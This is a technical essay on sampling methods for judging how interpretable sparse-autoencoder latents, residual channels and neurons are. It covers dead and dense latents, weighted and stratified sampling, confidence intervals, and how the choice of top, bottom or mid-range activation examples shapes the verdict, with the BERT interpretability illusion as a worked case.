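Excluding ultra-rare latents is harder to justify than excluding dead ones, because ultra-rare latents do activate. If 70 percent of the 3,636 latents that Bricken and colleagues kept were interpretable and none of the ultra-rare ones were, the share among all live latents would be 65 percent. The exclusion matters much more in Nanda's dictionary, where 60 percent of latents are ultra-rare. Six of the first eight latents outside that group seemed interpretable (75 percent), but counting the ultra-rare ones as uninterpretable would lower the share to 30 percent. Eight latents are too few for a reliable estimate.

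### Reviving dead latents

Dead latents tend to stay dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a latent that never activates gets zero gradient on its encoder weights, so training cannot move it towards a useful direction. The paper studies outlier channels as one cause of dead latents. For example, suppose one channel is near 100 on every token while the others stay near 1. If a latent's encoder weight on that channel starts at −0.1, the channel contributes about −10 to its pre-activation on every token, and the other channels may never bring the total above zero.

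Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. Four times during training, they looked for latents that had been silent for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then did the following:

1. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs.
2. For each dead latent they drew one of these inputs, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. They pointed the latent's decoder and encoder along that input, with the encoder scaled to a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.
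4. They reset the Adam optimiser's running averages for the changed weights.

The new latent's encoder vector is short, so the latent fires only weakly at first and doesn't disrupt the others. Resampling increased the number of latents in the mostly interpretable cluster. It also changes the pool of latents to sample from, since the new ones initially point toward the inputs the SAE reconstructs worst.

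A resampling rule can also keep latents out of the pool. Nanda reset every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and acknowledged that this stopped the SAE from learning concepts that really are that rare.

A second method adds an auxiliary loss. The dead latents alone try to rebuild the part of $x$ that the main reconstruction missed, and training also minimises

$$\|(x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e}\|^2$$

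where $\hat{e}$ is their attempt. This gives them a gradient even though they are silent in the main reconstruction. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested it on SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on text embeddings from a search system rather than on a residual stream. With 64 latents active at a time, the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38, or from 29 percent to 0.4 percent. With 128 active, it fell from 1,296 to 184. These are averages over only three runs, and the runs varied a lot.

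The share of dead latents in residual-stream SAEs now depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several types on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with 16,384 latents. On the evaluation text, 3 percent of latents never activated in a TopK SAE, compared with 71 percent in a ReLU SAE trained on the same layer. Their method, ScopeSAE, selects the layer that matters most to the prediction at each token, and 0.2 percent of its latents never activated.

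A low dead rate doesn't guarantee a useful pool. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found many dead latents when few could be active at once, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected during the test. In a longer test they would have counted as live, but they would have been no more useful.

Reviving dead latents can also lower the interpretable share of live latents while raising the interpretable share of all latents. For example, a dictionary might have 30 dead latents and 70 live ones, of which 49 are interpretable. If a new training method revives all 30 and 12 of them are interpretable, the share among live latents drops from 70 to 61 percent, while the share among all latents rises from 49 to 61 percent. A paper that reported only the share among live latents would make the new method look worse, even though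 it produced 12 more interpretable latents.

### Two uses of pruning

In weight-sparse transformers the pool consists of nodes, and researchers remove nodes by pruning. Gao and colleagues pruned for two quite different purposes.

The displayed random residual nodes were drawn after pruning on general pretraining data to remove dead nodes, which is like leaving dead latents out of a dictionary. This pruning removes nodes that aren't needed for any of that data, and it doesn't favour nodes for a particular concept.

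They also pruned models down to the nodes that a single task needs. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser learned an on-off switch for every node by minimising

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. A switched-off node stays frozen at its average value over the pretraining data. The aim was the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15. For the quotation-mark task, the final circuit had 12 nodes. Most of the models in the study have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, which makes 65,536 reads and writes of residual channels before counting any neurons.

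Task pruning keeps the nodes that matter for the task. The two versions of a quotation-mark prompt differ only in the opening mark, so the nodes that survive are likely to be the ones that track this easily named difference. Even if nodes were drawn at random from the 12 that survive, their ratings wouldn't represent the model's nodes in general.

The two kinds of pruning are less distinct than they look. If pruning on general data removes only nodes with no effect at all, it keeps every live node in the pool. If it also removes nodes with a small effect, the sample is biased towards nodes that the model relies on heavily. A fair report would include how much the loss rose and how many nodes the pruning removed.

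### The four-weight rule

Weight-sparse training can create dead neurons. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A neuron whose weights are all small compared with its neighbours' could lose them all and be disconnected from the rest of the model. To make this less likely, they avoided zeroing a weight if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values.

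They were later unsure whether they would use the rule again. It made the models slightly worse at predicting text, and its effect on interpretability was unclear. They also worried that it kept alive some irrelevant neurons that would otherwise have died, which could make randomly sampled nodes look less monosemantic.

If they are right, random samples from these models understate how interpretable weight-sparse training can make a network. The rule doesn't apply to residual channels directly, but a neuron that it keeps alive can still write unrelated activity to a channel that would otherwise be clean. Pruning before the draw may undo some of this by removing nodes that have no effect, but it can't remove the unrelated activity from a useful channel. The rule also didn't solve the original problem, since many neurons still died. Comparing random nodes from models trained with and without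 the rule would show how much it matters.

### Filters that remove live units

Some studies filter far more strictly than a dead-unit test would. Zeng and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each SAE but drew them only from latents that had an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens.

| SAE | Active at least once | Passed the filter | Average score (1 to 5) |
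|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 99.8% | 5,319 (32%) | 4.44 |
| TopK | 97.0% | 2,916 (18%) | 4.15 |
| RouteSAE | 99.7% | 2,784 (17%) | 4.25 |

RouteSAE, an earlier method, trains a separate component to choose the layer. GPT-4o scored each latent by reading the contexts that most activated it. The paper calls all latents that pass the filter "interpretable features", although the filter measures only how strongly and how often they fire.

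Requiring four contexts is reasonable, because a judge can't find a pattern in one or two. The activation threshold is harder to defend. Both Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations match a latent's explanation better than weak ones, so a pool of latents that reach high values may well be cleaner than average. A threshold of 15 can also mean different things in different SAEs, because their activations can be on different scales.

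The scores are therefore weak evidence about the typical live latent. Of the TopK SAE's roughly 15,900 live latents, about 13,000 had no chance of being drawn. The average for all live latents would be about 1.6 if every excluded latent had scored 1, and 4.8 if every one had scored 5. The same calculation for ScopeSAE gives a range from 2.1 to 4.8, so the ranking of the two methods could change if all live latents were included.

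The filter does not obviously favour ScopeSAE, though. Nearly twice as many ScopeSAE latents as TopK latents passed it, so ScopeSAE got the higher score from a less selective sample. Scoring another 100 latents that failed the filter would replace the wide ranges with an estimate, and would take as much work as the original test.

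## Drawing the sample: equal chances, weighting and sample size

After settling the pool and the exclusions, researchers have to decide how likely each remaining unit is to be drawn. Most give every live unit the same chance regardless of its firing rate, which can differ between live units by a factor of a thousand or more.

### What the weights mean

Let $c_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is interpretable and 0 if it isn't, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that unit. Then

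$$\text{share interpretable} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If every weight is 1, the result is the fraction of units that are interpretable. If the weight is the unit's firing rate, the result is the fraction of all firings that come from interpretable units. The weight can also be the unit's causal effect, which researchers measure by switching the unit off, or holding it at its average, and recording how much the model's predictions change. The result is then roughly the fraction of the units' total effect on the predictions that comes from interpretable units.

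These fractions can be far apart. Take an invented pool of 10,000 live latents:

| Group | Latents | Firing rate | Interpretable | Activations in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 9,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 9,000 |
| Frequent | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 30% | 1,000,000 |

When every latent has an equal chance of being drawn, 7,200 rare + 300 frequent = 7,500 of the 10,000 latents are interpretable, or 75 percent. Weighted by firing rate, 7,200 + 300,000 = 307,200 of the 1,009,000 activations come from interpretable latents, or 30 percent. To weight by effect, suppose that a rare latent changes the output 100 times as much as a frequent one each time it fires. The rare and frequent groups then have weights of 900,000 and 1,000,000, and interpretable latents account for 54 percent of the total weight.

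Someone browsing the dictionary at random will understand three latents in four, but fewer than one in three of the latents that fire on a sentence they type in. In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, those that respond to an arbitrary sentence often lack a crisp explanation. They recommend reporting the firing-weighted average alongside the equally weighted one. Their extreme case is an SAE in which a few latents with no clear meaning reconstruct almost everything, while a huge number of others each detect one pair of adjacent tokens. This SAE would have an excellent equally weighted average but a poor firing-weighted one.

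Weighting latents by how often they fire also reduces two problems with the pool. Dead latents get a weight of zero and ultra-rare ones almost zero, so the cut-off for excluding them hardly matters. If a latent splits into several that fire on separate tokens, their firing rates add up to the original rate, so splitting alone doesn't change the share.

To draw latents in proportion to firing rate, a researcher can list every activation in a body of text and pick from that list at random. Picking a random token and then one of the latents active on it gives the same odds only if every token has the same number of active latents, as in a TopK SAE. Otherwise, this second method favours latents that fire on tokens where few others do.

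Firing rates are not useful weights for raw residual channels, which are nonzero on nearly every token. Causal effect is a better weight, but the effects of removing individual units don't simply add up. If two units have the same function, removing either one alone may seem harmless. The weights also depend on whether the researcher measures the change in the model's loss or in another quantity.

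### Stratified sampling

A sample of 100 latents drawn with equal chances from the invented pool would include about ten frequent ones. Those ten would account for 99 percent of the firing weight, so a firing-weighted estimate would have a margin of error of about ±28 percentage points.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The researcher divides the pool into groups, called strata, draws a set number of units at random from each, and combines the results:

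$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of latents sampled from stratum $h$ that are interpretable, and $W_h$ is that stratum's share of the pool's total weight. Suppose a researcher draws 50 latents from each group and finds that 40 of the rare ones and 15 of the frequent ones are interpretable.

| Question | $W$ for rare | $W$ for frequent | Estimate | Margin of error |
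|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents | 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% | ±10 points |
| Share of activity | 0.009 | 0.991 | 30% | ±13 points |

The margin for the share of activity is less than half what it was, while the margin for the share of latents is slightly wider than the ±8 points of a simple random sample. Without reweighting, the researcher would report 55 of 100, which does not estimate either share.

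*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this kind of design on a protein model, drawing 50 latents from each of three firing-rate bins. The bins held equal numbers of latents, so an unweighted average describes the typical latent in the range they covered. But that range ran only from the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing rate, so the sample includes none of the most active 40 percent of latents, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

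### Are dense latents interpretable?

The gap between the equal and firing-weighted shares depends on the latents that fire most. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens.

Dense latents can arise because the usual sparsity rules limit only the average number of latents active per token. One latent firing on 20 percent of tokens adds as much to that average as 20 latents firing on 1 percent each. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as firing rate rose, however sparse the SAE. The Boltz-1 study found almost no crisply interpretable latents in its high-frequency band. Zhang and Wang found a much smaller gap, about two points, between the most active quarter of latents and the rest, though they ranked latents by share of total activation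 rather than firing rate.

A low score doesn't prove that a latent is noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) removed all the directions covered by an SAE's dense latents from a residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the stream itself.

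Some dense latents have simple meanings. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Others, near the end of the model, raise or lower the chance that the next token begins with a particular letter. These first-letter latents made up 21 of the dense latents at layer 25, or about a fifth, which implies about 105 dense latents at that layer. If 100 latents were drawn with equal chances from a dictionary of 16,384, the sample would include fewer than one dense latent on average, even though dense latents together account for more than ten activations on a typical token.

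Other dense latents have a function but would probably fail an ordinary reading test. About 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25 have an unusually large share of their encoder weights in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, although for many of them that share may still be small. Sun and colleagues found the text that activates these latents hard to interpret. But removing some of them changed the model's confidence, measured by the entropy of its predictions, far more than removing latents from a random control group of 50. A sample weighted by causal effect would therefore give these latents a lot of weight.

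Another group of latents seems to change meaning with the text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent in turn, and a judge model compared the resulting text with examples of what the latent had responded to. The judge found 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 71 percent when they came from other documents. This pair was among those that responded best to steering, so the figures don't describe dense latents in general, but they suggest that looking for one fixed meaning can be the wrong test.

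Even so, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they studied. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson gave plausible interpretations of six of the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million. That dictionary came from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the outputs of MLP blocks instead of reconstructing the residual stream. This evidence is hard to summarize as one percentage. I think it suggests that many dense latents do something real, but that the usual interpretation methods work on a smaller share of them than of rarer latents.

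Training can also remove dense latents. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of the firing rate, which removed most of them but made reconstruction somewhat worse. When every latent counted equally, average interpretability showed no clear pattern among the types of SAE they compared. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score better than the standard version. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress, because the penalty might only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

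### How many units are enough

Suppose a rater finds 24 of 30 randomly drawn units interpretable. The estimate is 80 percent, but another 30 units would probably give a different figure. A 95 percent Wilson interval contains every true share $p$ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

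$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Interpretable | Sample | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 | 200 | 74% to 85% |

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* uses an exact method, which gives a slightly wider interval of 61 to 92 percent for 24 of 30 units. Pool size makes almost no difference, so 30 units from a pool of 30 million are about as informative as 30 from a pool of 16,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many units.

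Comparing two pools takes larger samples. If 24 of 30 latents are interpretable in one SAE and 21 of 30 in another, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. With 200 latents from each and the same percentages, the margin would be about 8 points, just small enough to tell the two SAEs apart.

Estimating an average score on a continuous scale often takes fewer units. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs with 32,768 latents, the average explanation score was 0.72, and half of the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average of a random sample of 30 would be within about 0.05 of the true average.

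### Units that are not independent

The Wilson formula assumes that the units are independent. A random sample of 200 latents from one dictionary meets this assumption for claims about that dictionary, but not for claims about SAEs in general, because all 200 come from one training run on one layer, and anything unusual about that run affects all of them.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With $m$ units in each cluster, the sample is worth about

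$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent units, where $\rho$ measures how much more alike two units are if they share a cluster. Twenty latents from each of ten dictionaries make 200. If $\rho$ is only 0.05, they are worth about 103 independent latents. If it is 0.2, they are worth 42. More dictionaries with fewer latents from each would give a better estimate for the same amount of rating.

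Dense latents also form small clusters. Sun and colleagues found that they tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair covering the positive and negative sides of a single line. A sample that includes both latents partly counts the same thing twice. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained with different seeds find the same overall set of dense directions but divide it into different latents, so the individual latents depend on the training run.

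Raters create clusters too, since a strict rater lowers the score of every unit they judge. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) accounted for this when comparing two SAE types. Each rater judged latents of both types from every site and layer, in random order and almost always without knowing where the latents came from. The analysis compared only latents that shared a model, site, layer and rater, so a strict rater or a difficult layer affected both types equally. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the 90 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so even 342 ratings were not enough to establish which type was more interpretable.

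Automated scoring also has errors that are shared across latents. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents on four bodies of text. For an SAE on Pythia-160M, the average score on one common test ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text. Drawing more latents would narrow the interval around each average but would not remove the difference between them. Individual latents' scores were far less stable. When the team redrew the example texts at random from a single source, a latent's first score on that test barely predicted its second.

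### Fixing the draw in advance

Researchers who see the results before they fix the sample can bias it without meaning to. Suppose 60 percent of all latents are interpretable. If someone draws five samples of 30 and reports only the one with the highest interpretable share, that share will average about 70 percent. Excluding latents late can also inflate the result. If 18 of 30 latents are interpretable and the researcher then decides that six of the other 12 fire too rarely to judge, the share rises from 60 to 75 percent.

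Researchers can guard against biased selection by writing down the pool, the exclusions, the sample size and the random seed before looking at any unit. The seed is the number that determines a computer's random choices, so publishing it lets anyone repeat the draw. A unit that turns out to be impossible to judge should stay in the denominator or be counted separately.

Exclusion rules that seem minor can remove much of the pool. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples per latent, they lost 51 percent of the latents sampled from an SAE on Apertus-8B, an open language model. Researchers can choose such a rule after a small pilot, provided they leave the pilot units out of the final sample.

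A first result can reveal a flaw in the design. The Boltz-1 study first compared latents that recurred across training runs with latents that didn't, matching the two groups by firing rate, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in the high-frequency band, where almost nothing was interpretable, so the next design used less active latents. The change was reasonable, and the study discloses it, so readers know that the results apply to a band chosen partly because it contains interpretable latents.

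## Showing a feature through its top, bottom and middle examples

A person or a language model has to judge each sampled unit. Nobody can read every token on which a unit was active, so the judge sees a selection of short passages, often ten to forty. The choice of passages can change the verdict on a unit.

### From a corpus to a display

Most studies make displays in much the same way. The figures below come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

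1. Run the model over a corpus, a large collection of text. The researchers used 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens.
2. Record the unit's activation at every token.
3. Sort the tokens by activation.
4. Choose some of them and cut out a short passage around each. The researchers chose 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent.
5. Highlight the tokens where the unit was active, and give the strength of each activation.

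The available examples depend on the corpus. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the open model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent of latents never fired on this web text, compared with only 1 percent on the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAEs' training data. If a latent responds to something hundreds of tokens back, a 32-token passage won't reveal it, and the researchers expected their method to describe such latents badly. A single long article can also fill the whole display unless researchers take at most one passage from each document.

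### Four rules on one list of activations

Suppose a unit was active in 20 passages and the display has room for four. The activations are made up.

| Subject of the passage | Activations |
|---|---|
| Chess | 10.0, 9.4, 9.1, 8.2 |
| Court rulings | 6.3, 5.4, 3.2, 2.8 |
| No common theme | 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

A percentile is the value with a given percentage of the activations below it. Here 12 of the 20 activations lie below 2.5, so the 60th percentile is 2.5.

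| Rule | Example of a display | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The four highest | 10.0, 9.4, 9.1, 8.2 | chess |
| Four at random beyond the 60th percentile | 9.4, 8.2, 5.4, 2.8 | chess and court rulings |
| The four nearest the 60th percentile | 3.2, 2.8, 2.2, 1.9 | unclear, perhaps court rulings |
| One from each interval: 0–2.5, 2.5–5, 5–7.5, 7.5–10 | 0.8, 3.2, 6.3, 9.1 | chess and court rulings, with some noise |

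Taking the four highest-ranked passages gives the same display every time, but the judge never sees the court rulings. Drawing four at random from the eight passages above the 60th percentile nearly always shows both themes, since only one of the 70 possible draws contains chess alone. Choosing the passages nearest the 60th percentile leaves out chess because they come from a narrow band, so researchers who use this rule need to apply it at several percentiles.

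Sampling from evenly spaced intervals covers the whole range of activations but doesn't show how common each kind of text is. Court rulings get two of the four places although they make up only a fifth of the passages on the invented list. Researchers can instead form groups with equal numbers of activations. *DECODE* (2026) describes residual-stream latents with five passages from each of four such groups. With the invented list, half the passages shown this way would have activations of 1.5 or less and no shared theme.

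Some researchers combine ways of choosing passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses the passages with the highest activation and others drawn with probability proportional to their activation. A proportional draw from the invented list would pick chess 56 percent of the time, court rulings 27 percent, and one of the other passages 17 percent.

### Why residual channels need both ends

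A latent's ReLU turns negative values into zero, so its display has top examples but no bottom ones. A residual channel has no ReLU, and the model can use its negative values as easily as its positive ones. For example, if a neuron has a weight of −2 on a channel, a value of −5 there adds 10 to the neuron's input.

Which end of a channel counts as the top is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of a channel, along with every weight that writes to it or reads from it, swaps its top and bottom examples but leaves the predictions of a model with RMSNorm exactly the same. Unlike most rotations, this change keeps every zero weight at zero, so it also works in weight-sparse transformers. A display with only top examples therefore leaves out an arbitrarily chosen end of the channel.

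The top and bottom examples may show opposite concepts, such as formal and informal writing, or unrelated ones. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the five concepts have coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 along the first channel. If only one concept is present at a time, at a strength of up to 1, the channel's highest values all come from the first concept and its lowest all come from the third and fourth. The second and fifth never raise it above 0.31, so they appear only in the middle. A reader would therefore find one of the five concepts in the top examples and two more in the bottom examples.

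Researchers also need a rule for combining their judgments of a channel's two ends. Suppose 60 percent of ends make sense and the two ends of a channel are independent. Then 36 percent of channels pass if both ends must make sense, and 84 percent pass if at least one must.

"Bottom" should mean the lowest values, whatever their sign. If a channel's average is well above zero, even its lowest values may be positive.

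### When the 95th percentile is zero

Percentiles work badly for units that are usually inactive. If a unit's activation is zero on 97 percent of tokens and positive on the rest, its 95th percentile is zero. The passages "nearest the 95th percentile" are then arbitrary text on which the unit was inactive. Drawing at random from everything at or above the 95th percentile is no better, because every token qualifies and about 97 percent of the draws will have zero activation. Even if the unit detects a single concept perfectly, a judge would see no pattern in these examples.

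In general, if a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is otherwise zero, its $q$th percentile is zero whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{q}{100}$$

For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, even the 99.9th percentile is zero.

Leaving out the zeros before calculating percentiles fixes this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the highest examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the unit that is zero on 97 percent of tokens, the 95th percentile of its nonzero activations is the 99.85th percentile of all its activations.

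Raw residual channels seldom have this problem because they are rarely exactly zero. But Gao and colleagues also count individual neurons as nodes in weight-sparse transformers, and a neuron may be inactive on most tokens. A percentile rule that works for the channels could therefore fail for the neurons.

### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence against relying on top examples. Its annotators found patterns for about 80 percent of both channels and random directions. The experiment mainly tested whether those patterns stayed the same when the corpus changed.

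The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for question answering, a random selection from Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768-channel final-layer vector at the marker that opens the sentence. For each of 25 channels and 33 random directions, they found the ten sentences from a single corpus with the highest activations. For comparison, they made 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random.

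The top sentences for channel 221 followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. In the Quora corpus, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they reported events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear explanation that failed on the other two. Across all four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per channel.

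Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one corpus can be far from those in another. A simple classifier could tell which corpus most sentences came from using only their vectors.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a common theme, even if the direction has no meaning. Unusual sentences made the illusion worse. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 channels. These outliers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent.

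Differences between annotators were the third cause. One annotator found 23 patterns in 24 sets, while another found 23 in 40. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and only one did in another 38 percent. A single annotator would therefore have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, a much higher chance baseline than 14 percent.

Some channels did have a meaning that held across corpora. The researchers divided each channel's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within any one corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of word-channel pairs, against 1.7 percent expected by chance. A steady trend appeared in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. This method used the whole range of activations.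 Someone looking only at the top examples could easily miss such a trend, because the ten most extreme sentences usually have other things in common.

One response is to use a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies MLP neurons that promote a particular next token, takes its top prompts from the Pile and finds that every set draws on at least two of the Pile's component collections. But mixing corpora doesn't guarantee that the top examples will come from more than one. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a channel's top ten in one corpus with its top ten in another, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other 62 percent, pooling the two corpora would have produced a top ten from just one of them. Showing the top examples from each corpus separately is safer.

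The interpretability scores of SAE latents also depend on the corpus. van der Ben and colleagues measured how well a latent's scores agreed across four corpora. For two models and four scoring methods, agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Some disagreement is reasonable, since Wikipedia contains little text that would activate a latent for computer code. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

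### Weak activations fit explanations less well

Bricken and colleagues had relied mostly on top examples in earlier work, which they came to see as a weakness. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, they divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew examples from all of them. In the human ratings, an annotator judged each interval separately against an explanation based on the whole range. The higher intervals fitted the explanations better than the lower ones.

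In their latent for Arabic script, for example, 98 percent of the tokens with an activation above 5 were Arabic script, compared with 25 percent of the tokens where the latent was barely active. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so even 25 percent is almost 200 times its share in ordinary text. The weakest activations therefore still carry information about Arabic, but a judge who saw ten of them would typically find seven or eight tokens that are not Arabic.

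One possible reason, according to Bricken and colleagues, is that the latent's direction lies at a slight angle to the direction of the concept. Suppose the angle is 20 degrees:

$$d = 0.94\,c + 0.34\,u$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction, $c$ is the direction of Arabic script, and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that represents another concept. Without the bias, Arabic script at strength 10 gives an activation of 9.4, and the other concept at strength 10 gives 3.4. If neither concept is ever stronger than 10 and they never occur together, every activation above 3.4 comes from Arabic script, and the examples below 3.4 are a mixture of the two concepts.

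Sometimes the test is wrong instead. Bricken and colleagues also studied a latent for DNA sequences, using a short program that matched strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent often activated weakly on text that the program didn't match. The researchers read a selection of these cases and found that all but two did involve DNA, written with spaces or other characters that the program didn't allow for.

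The choice of examples also affects the explanations that language models write. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares three ways of choosing examples for more than 500 latents: the highest activations, random activations, and equal numbers from ten groups ordered by strength. It tests each explanation on 100 active passages, ten from each group, and 100 inactive ones. Explanations based on the highest activations were more specific and better at ruling out inactive text, but they had lower accuracy overall and missed many of the weaker activations, which a test on the highest activations alone would not have shown. Explanations based on the whole range of activations covered more of the active text but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

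### Choosing the most informative inputs

Showing human judges the whole range of activations can be expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to make it affordable for neurons in two vision networks, where the examples are images instead of passages. They wanted to know how well an explanation such as "dog" matches a neuron's behaviour on all 50,000 images in a test set. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), points out that rating only the top images can't show this. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the explanation "animal" fits every top image, and the judges never see that the neuron doesn't respond to cats.

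Their measure was the correlation between activation and concept:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

For image $i$, $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c_i$ records whether the concept is present, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Paying people to label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of missing it entirely.

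The solution was importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The ideal is to draw each image with probability proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$. The true labels aren't known in advance, so the researchers estimated them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They drew from these estimated probabilities 80 percent of the time and from all images equally the other 20 percent. If $q_i$ is the resulting chance of drawing image $i$, the estimate from $n$ draws is

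$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{drawn } i} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

An image with ten times the usual chance of selection therefore counts for a tenth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The earlier version also tested a simpler scheme based only on the square of the activation. It was less accurate than the scheme with SigLIP but much more accurate than giving every image an equal chance, and it would be easy to apply to text.

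The other obstacle was that raters mislabelled about 23 percent of images. Among 1,000 random images with one true example, they would wrongly mark about 230 others. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. If 5 percent of images contain a concept and two of three raters see it in an image, a majority vote counts it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15 percent. If all three see it, the probability is 66 percent. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two methods together cut the total cost by a factor of about 40.

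The final study tested five methods of writing explanations on 100 neurons in each network, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. It cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for the usual approach. The best method, the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Methods in which a language model was given the top images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their explanations were too specific.

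### What top examples do establish

Top examples show what kind of text drives a unit to its highest values in a particular corpus. If they include two unrelated concepts, the unit is polysemantic, but even if they all share one concept, the unit may still respond more weakly to others.

How much the most extreme examples leave out depends on the unit. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens has 1,000 activations, so the top 20 are 2 percent of them. A raw channel has a value at nearly every token, so its 20 highest and 20 lowest values are only 0.0004 percent of the total.

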